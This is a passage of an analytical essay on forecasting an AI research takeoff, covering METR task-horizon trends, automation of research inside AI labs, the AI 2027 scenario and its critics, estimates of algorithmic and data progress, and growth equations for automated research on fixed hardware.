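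How much Witkin's objections delay the forecast depends on whether METR's human testers are slower than experts who know the project by the same factor on every task. If the testers always took ten times as long, all the horizons would be ten times too long, and the forecast would be delayed by 3.3 doublings, or a little over a year at a four-month doubling time. If the factor grows as tasks get longer, the growth rate is also wrong, and the delay has no obvious limit.

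METR's November tests, which included tasks that call for judgment, give some reason to expect the second case. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check. This method is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

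### Work inside the laboratories

Records of real work at AI companies avoid the problem of artificial tasks. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude carries out the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues, citing the same report, put the share at 1 per cent in March. The rise is steep, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the 26 per cent could consist mainly of the jobs that were easiest to hand over.

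OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two months later, gives more detailed estimates of how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents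 now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggled with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. An "intern" that can do a few days' work therefore still needs supervision, since agents working alone fail at most tasks that would take a person a day.

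Naam argues from such data that the popular charts are badly wrong. He finds that the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI agents can handle with 80% success, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have under those extrapolations.

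OpenAI's percentages also allow a rough estimate of the 50% horizon. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two ranges of task length, a curve of the kind METR uses crosses 50% at about 50 minutes for the March figures and about 2 hours 10 minutes for the October figures. That is one doubling every five months, close to the pace on METR's tasks. On the same two curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, so the estimates are shaky, especially for tasks much shorter than two hours. But they suggest why the same data can look like fast progress to one reader and slow progress to another. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, while their reliability on short tasks seems to have improved little.

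If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work kept doubling every five months, it would reach a working month around May 2029, about two years later than the date from METR's tasks with a four-month doubling time. Real work is much harder for AI agents than benchmarks suggest, but on these figures this delays the forecast by years rather than decades. The 80% horizon would take far longer at its recent pace, which matters more if automated research requires reliable agents.

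*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) is an outside test of whole research projects. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and the researchers may have judged the agents' answers by whether they resembled their own. Still, the result fits OpenAI's description of where its agents fall short.

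Some evidence supports the other side. Chan and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the conference itself. They also cite work in which models sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed. Such prediction is a form of research judgment, so models have at least some.

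### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a scenario in which an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. This is a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, but faster and more cheaply. A timeline model by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supported the date. One version of the model extrapolated METR's horizons to the length at which coding would be automated, allowed for the gap between benchmarks and real work, and then moved the date earlier because AI would already be speeding up research.

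The model also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the current doubling takes *D* months, all future doublings together take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*D*

months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This curve makes little difference to a nearby threshold. It reaches a working month from 16 hours in 12 months, compared with 13.5 on an ordinary exponential. For distant thresholds, the difference is enormous. The ordinary exponential needs 41 months to reach ten working years, by which time the accelerating curve has already passed every possible length.

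The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. A model that can manage only one-minute tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as a model that can manage 16-hour tasks, if both have the same doubling time. The pseudonymous critic titotal criticized the forecast partly on these grounds in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence for the accelerating curve and that it largely determined the result, whatever AI systems could currently do.

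Lifland conceded several errors in his reply and revised the model, but he defended the possibility of an accelerating curve. He argued that someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year project, so each doubling should become easier as AI systems approach full competence. This is a reasonable argument about very long tasks, but it does not show that the acceleration has already begun or that 10 per cent is the right figure. The shorter doubling times since 2024 do not show this either, because a trend can speed up once without continuing to speed up.

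The forecasters' group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model in December 2025 that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than their old model had, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague, Brendan Halstead, put the doubling time for horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. The group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028, a year later than the scenario predicted.

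By November 2026, there was evidence that events were far behind the scenario, and other evidence that they were slightly ahead of it. Naam calculates that the scenario's chart overstates the tasks AI can do in real research by a factor of more than 100. Its authors had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ a good deal. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario. He relies on a METR investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigation found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

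The two writers could both be right, because they compare different things. Agents that complete thousands of short tasks can help a researcher a great deal even if she still has to plan and check the work herself. In that case, the scenario would be too optimistic about how soon agents can work alone but roughly right about how soon they become useful. For a near takeoff in the laboratory family, usefulness matters at first, but agents eventually have to take over the planning and checking too.

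### Forecasters and researchers

Surveys of experts give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It used a demanding definition, under which AI had to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Simply multiplying the 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance implied by the experts' median date gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

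The panel has not forecast AI well. The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to move the date earlier, but AI improves fastest on benchmarks, and the panel's definition includes many jobs in which success is much harder to score.

Interviews with AI researchers provide fewer dates but more of the reasoning. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that do research alone. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path was clear, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Only two clearly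 dismissed the premise that AI could recursively improve itself.

The two groups have different evidence and incentives. Company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail. They also work for firms that need investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those firms. Academics work in a culture that rewards scepticism, and some said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a career. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the proportions are weak evidence of what the whole field thinks.

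Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Some thought AI would easily generate ideas but struggle to pick out the good ones. A PhD student argued that the best ideas are exceptions, whereas models tend to learn what is typical. METR's tests and OpenAI's records a year later showed a similar weakness.

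Other participants had more confidence in the trend. One, from a leading company, said that if METR's chart held, "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a 40-hour horizon might be five doublings away. By METR's measurement at the time, GPT-5 was about four doublings short. At seven months per doubling, closing that gap would have taken until about the start of 2028. If the press reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, it took 13 months.

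### Definitions and disagreements about fact

Much of the spread in published dates comes from different definitions of the target. In the survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, changing the target alone moved the median by 69 years. But people differ by only about a year if they agree that the threshold is software tasks that take a working month and disagree only about METR's doubling time. Replacing METR's tasks with OpenAI's real work adds roughly two more years.

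The gap of about twenty years between the AI Futures forecasts and the Institute's panel is harder to divide into differences of definition and actual disagreement. An automated coder is a much easier target than a system that outperforms top professionals in law, management and teaching, so some of the gap comes from the definitions. But forecasters can also disagree about how long the second achievement will take to follow the first. Someone who expects automated coders to take over AI research quickly will expect a short interval, so the stricter definition hardly changes the date. A forecaster who thinks research judgment will improve slowly, because nobody can score it, may accept every date in METR's trend and still expect the broader system to take decades longer.

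## Whether progress comes from new algorithms or from more compute

The laboratory family of scenarios requires algorithmic efficiency to keep rising while the number of chips stays fixed. Most studies find that the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen by about two thirds or more each year, which seems to support these scenarios. But AI companies were also multiplying their compute during those years, and some of the gain credited to better algorithms may have depended on larger training runs.

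### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it as the gain in capability that added compute does not explain. Economists similarly measure technological progress as the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual model as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *T* is training compute, and *C* is an index of capability that would rise in proportion to *T* if algorithms never changed. If *T* rises tenfold and *C* rises thirtyfold, *A* must have tripled.

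Estimating algorithmic progress requires the training compute, capability score and release date of many models. Companies often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, so there is little data. One method is to fit a line to the training compute of successive models that reach a chosen level of capability. With few models, the estimate can be far off. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

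The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, used this method in an earlier paper but now doubts its assumption that all companies have equally good software at any given date. Dropping that assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual baseline. It used more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well models predict text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year and a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns from large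 amounts of text, but not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

Later estimates include at least some post-training. Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker found 3.5 times a year for the two stages together, though Ho lists the same study's estimate as 3. In 2025, Ho and another group of co-authors estimated 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

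| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | 3 to 3.5 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and other co-authors, 2025 | 6, 10 or 20 times | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026, best guess for all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 80 per cent intervals and others are wider. MIRI's headline figure also measures something somewhat different, which is how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. As a reader's comment on the post notes, the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Matching an inefficient model with less compute is easier than improving on an efficient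 one, so the figure is better evidence of how fast capabilities spread than of how fast the best algorithms improve.

People inside the companies give similar rates, but they may count some gains twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that uses its chips at 60 per cent of their theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a problem, and the figure falls to 40 per cent until engineers restore it to 60. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain from better software. An outsider who counts the new chips has already included that gain, so multiplying the two figures counts it twice.

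Even on a cautious reading, the table implies that efficiency has risen several-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. At ten times a year, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Both are Transformers, the kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and Ho finds it hard to see how the differences between them could account for so large a gain.

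### The Transformer and the smaller improvements

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual innovations. They trained a small Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the network during training, and the method of representing each word's position in a sentence. Most of the replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

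The improvements also overlapped. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that it replaced, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they had not tested:

- a factor of about 2 for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word;
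- about 3 for better datasets;
- about 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens.

That brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

The researchers found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and Transformers at different sizes, from 1.6 million to roughly 20 to 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

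The ratio grows because the two designs improve at different rates. In both, the prediction error *L* falls with training compute *T* along a power law,

*L* = *L*₀ + *aT*^−α

where *L*₀ is the error that no model can remove. Suppose the LSTM has exponent α and the Transformer a larger exponent β. For a Transformer trained with compute *T*, the number of times more compute an equally good LSTM would need grows in proportion to *T*^(β/α − 1). If the exponents were equal, the Transformer's advantage would be the same at every scale. Because β is larger, the advantage keeps growing. On the study's extrapolation it rises by 63 per cent a year when compute rises 4.1-fold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles it.

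Four other Transformer components introduced after 2017 give about the same modest saving at every size. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer without them, and its error fell with scale at almost the same rate as a modern Transformer's.

They identified one other gain that grows with scale. Under the 2020 guidance known as Kaplan scaling, developers were supposed to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study showed that model size and the amount of training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the earlier guidance wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew. By 2023, correcting the mistake improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 3.7.

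At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Their product is roughly 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 that the study was meant to explain. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of this combined gain. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose effects both depend on scale, together account for 88 per cent.

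A company can therefore appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without inventing anything. If it trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer on more chips every year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that comparison it makes no progress. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of algorithmic progress may have brought a gain of about 20 times, compared with 32 times from ten years of Moore's law.

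The general finding is more reliable than the exact factors. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the 2023 figure assumes 1.3 × 10²², so the curves extend more than five orders of magnitude beyond the data. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result greatly. However, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Large LSTMs might also do better if researchers had spent years learning how to train them, as they have with large Transformers. Still, an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

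### If compute stops growing

In the usual model, *C* = *A* × *T*, a thousandfold improvement in algorithms is as good as a thousand times more training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative, in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

| Training compute *T* | Algorithmic efficiency *A* | *C* in the usual model | *C* in the alternative |
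|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

With training compute *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 1,000 adds nothing, because capability cannot exceed *T*², which is 10,000. Doubling the compute then quadruples capability, because larger runs can use algorithms that smaller runs could not.

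If this model were right, automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would produce a burst of progress that soon ended. The laboratory scenarios would fail unless the burst was large enough to count as a takeoff. A laboratory could prolong it by running its biggest training runs for longer or taking chips from other work, but not indefinitely. The hardware loop would still work, and would even be stronger, because every new chip would be more valuable. The low-compute scenarios would need an algorithm quite unlike those of the past decade.

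Cunningham and colleagues also give a reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their employers were building ever larger ones. If algorithms just happened to work best at scale, people might by now know an architecture that would lead to superintelligence but lack the chips to train it. They know of no such architecture, possibly because nobody has a reason to look for an algorithm that is too big to run, or any way to check that it works. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, the same researchers, or an AI doing their job, might look for ways to get more out of small runs instead, a shift economists call directed technical change.

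DeepSeek-V3 is a partial test of whether better algorithms can make up for limited compute, since export controls restricted its developer's access to the best chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. But the innovations that saved the most compute, including a mixture-of-experts design and a more compact form of the Transformer's attention mechanism, work best in large models, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Its developer made a large training run more efficient but did not show that a small run could produce an equally capable model.

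University researchers have been short of compute for much longer. This gave them strong reason to improve small models, but the total gain at small scale appears to be less than a hundredfold in about a decade. Several proposed replacements for the Transformer, from universities and elsewhere, roughly match it but don't clearly beat it. This counts against the reply, though not decisively, because many academics hope their ideas will be useful in large models, and none has had the help of a million automated researchers.

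Scale-dependence also makes the historical record a poor guide to what automated researchers could do. Ho points out that existing models of a software intelligence explosion exaggerate what research achieves, because they count gains that came partly from larger training runs as the result of research effort. But many of them also assume that efficiency only triples each year, while he thinks the rate is closer to tenfold, and correcting that makes an explosion look more likely. On balance he now considers one less likely than he did, but he still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automating AI research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale-dependence can support either side of the argument, depending on the rest of the model.

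### Better data

Training data has changed since GPT-2, along with compute and algorithms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that better data explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 of 2025. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages that occasionally contained mathematics or code. Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, designed to maximize its benchmark scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do far better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those.

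Companies behave as if data matter. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including "environments" where a model practises tasks and is scored automatically. Data can also replace a lot of compute through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

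In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim for pre-training by combining model designs from different years, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with datasets from different years. The datasets ranged from a collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and was filtered by a trained classifier. Better data brought most of the improvement, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered.

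This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who allow no more than a factor of about three for data. Much of the conflict probably comes from measuring different things. The 22,000-fold estimate they set out to explain measures progress in predicting ordinary text. One of its co-authors told MIT CSAIL that the method does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, which developers can tune a model to perform. Training on a million well-chosen algebra problems may greatly improve a model's mathematics score but barely improve its ability to predict the next word of an encyclopedia article. So the Transformer's growing advantage may explain most of the older gains in text prediction, while better data may explain more of the recent gains on tests of useful skills.

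Byrnes's rough breakdown of nanochat's cost savings fits this picture. Nanochat is a small open model that matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge at about a six-hundredth of the cost. Byrnes guesses, without having checked in detail, that better data cut the cost by a factor of 8, cheaper hardware by 6, better learning algorithms by 5, and engineering to suit the particular chips by 2.5.

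Ho thinks data and scale-dependence both matter, but that neither fully explains the numbers. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on machine-written data, and still found very fast progress. But he notes that in the year before he wrote, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

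If data are the main source of progress, a takeoff on fixed hardware becomes easier in some ways, because AI systems can write practice problems, build environments and filter text without a larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pre-training data gives a one-time boost, but post-training data could keep growing, and AI could produce much of it.

Distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability more cheaply, but it needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself improve the best models. Producing the data also takes inference compute, which most estimates of training compute leave out. For skills that no computer can score, such as choosing a research direction, companies still rely on human experts, who do not work faster as models improve. It is unclear how much this reliance matters. Sceptics of the data explanation say companies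 spend far more on researchers and experiments than on human-made examples, and one guess is that holding spending on those examples at $100 million a year per company would slow progress by less than a quarter.

### A new paradigm that needs little compute

All of this evidence comes from one line of research, large language models, which Byrnes believes will never reach superintelligence, however much compute and engineering developers add. In his "brain in a box" scenario, someone instead discovers a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, and superintelligence follows within two years, perhaps within a single training run.

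Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. Its design has to fit in a small genome and differs little from a chimpanzee's, yet it lets people do everything from farming to building rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found. Based on his views about what the brain computes, he guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system, with about a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022.

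Byrnes expects the final stage to be quick because a brain-like system would not learn by imitation. A language model gets much of its ability from copying human text, which makes it useful early but, in his view, leaves it with little to copy once it has caught up with human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work out everything for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but taking it far beyond that was not. Byrnes therefore expects most of the difficulty to come before anyone notices the new approach. He allows between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from there to superintelligence. By his reading, the scenario in *AI 2027* takes millions of person-years to cross the same gap. Recursive self-improvement could speed things up further, but his scenario does not depend on it.

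One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes admits that highly profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long, but he cites exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematics problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A problem can resist talented people for a long time and still have a short solution. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered, but they give no reason to expect someone to find this one soon. By Byrnes's own account, researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. The best argument for expecting the discovery soon is that compute on the scale of a human lifetime of thinking, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, has recently become cheap enough for many groups to experiment with.

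Another objection is that a copy of the brain may not fit in a gaming card's memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each one corresponds to one parameter stored in one byte, the copy would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than the card has. Comparing synapses to parameters is very rough, but the estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for the card to suffice.

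Critics also argue that AI has so far improved smoothly. Paul Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, would say that even before AI reaches human level, advantages such as speed, size and easy copying will make up for its weaknesses. Progress would then be visible for years. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff requires some obstacle that lets a system do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of effort, and he cannot think of one.

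Byrnes argues that years of research have produced only small improvements to the core learning algorithm of language models. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, these improvements have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He takes this as modest evidence that researchers soon get close to the best performance an approach allows with the data and hardware they have. If so, a new approach would not need a long period of refinement.

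That estimate leaves out some of the largest changes. Byrnes puts reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, in a separate category of progress that efficiency figures do not really capture. A commenter on his original post objects that it can be measured in the same way, because a small model trained with reinforcement learning can match a larger one trained without it. Ho cites one estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute. Those models arrived about seven years after the Transformer. If a brain-like system needed a comparable addition before it could do serious research, the world would have time to notice it. If the Navier–Stokes proof stands, reinforcement learning has probably already taken language models past existing human knowledge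 in at least one field, which weakens Byrnes's reason for thinking they will stall.

The history of the Transformer partly supports both sides. The invention was sudden, and by Gundlach and colleagues' figures it contributed more than all other advances of the period combined. But its benefits arrived gradually, because its advantage over older designs grew only as companies bought more chips. If a successor's advantage also grew with scale, its first large training run could deliver a gain that took the Transformer years, because the chips that companies bought for language models already exist. But someone would have to choose to make that run, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such an algorithm might perform no better than existing ones, or even worse, in the small experiments where researchers would first try it.

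## Whether automated research can speed itself up on fixed hardware

Even if better algorithms can keep raising efficiency without more chips, the laboratory scenarios also require each improvement to help produce the next by enough that progress speeds up. Otherwise, automating research would give a laboratory a jump in pace, perhaps a large one, before progress slowed again. The low-compute scenarios would lose only the growth after that jump, and the hardware loop would need its extra chips to make up for that loss.

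### The feedback loop as an equation

In the laboratory scenarios, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers or more capable ones, and these researchers then look for further improvements.

A fully automated workforce would be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size at millions of researchers by dividing the number of tokens a company's chips can generate in a day by the number a day of research takes. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens while working for up to eight hours on an AI research task. These figures imply 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

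A workforce of that size would speed up research once. Whether the pace then keeps rising depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists often model this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency *A* improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ sets how much faster research goes when more people work at once. Jones kept it at or below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how much harder further percentage gains become as *A* rises.

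If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, each further 1% gain takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fit this pattern.

Automation changes the result because research labour now grows with efficiency. If a laboratory has an amount of compute *K* for running AI researchers, doubling their efficiency lets it run twice as many, so *L* = *K* × *A*. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into Jones's equation and gets

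d*A*/d*t* = δ*K*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ−β) when *K* is fixed. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The condition for growth to speed up is usually written as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ is 1 and *r* is 1.5, then β is 2/3 and each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0.8 instead, β is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long. The gap between the two cases grows quickly, as the table shows for a first doubling of six months.

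| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 29 months | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| All ten doublings | 12 years | 5 years | 2 years and 2 months |

If *r* stayed at 1.5 forever, efficiency would become infinite after about 29 months. That is physically impossible, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. A takeoff depends on how far efficiency rises before then.

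Ord instead uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. When λ is 1 and β is two thirds, the returns to research effort are 1.5, but Ord's *r* is 1.33. The two numbers are easy to confuse because growth starts to accelerate when either one passes 1.

The weakest step in the derivation is *L* = *K* × *A*. It holds if *A* measures how efficiently a laboratory can run a system of fixed ability. But existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency, which produces more capable researchers rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. The assumption could well be too cautious, since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ord makes a similar point about models in which AI systems multiply without becoming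 more intelligent. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence.

### What the history of AI research implies

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast research effort and efficiency have grown. If the number of researchers doubles and efficiency doubles 1.4 times over the same period, *r* is about 1.4.

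Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which covers three subfields of AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of the central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's rate would then take five weeks. Reaching that pace would require efficiency to rise more than 350-fold on the same chips while *r* stayed constant.

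The average λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, whereas Jones allowed at most a doubling. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, which other forecasters use, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of 17 months. So even a firm estimate of *r* would show only whether progress accelerates, because the speed also depends on λ.

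Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true *r* may differ from these estimates. It may be lower because some past gains, like the Transformer's, depended on growing compute. It may be higher because most estimates leave out post-training and better tools for AI agents. Counting authors could bias the result either way, since the count may include people who contributed little or miss neighbouring fields that contributed a lot.

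The equation itself may also fail. Economists have tested it against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether it would still hold if the workforce grew a thousandfold. It might not, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

### Forethought's forecast

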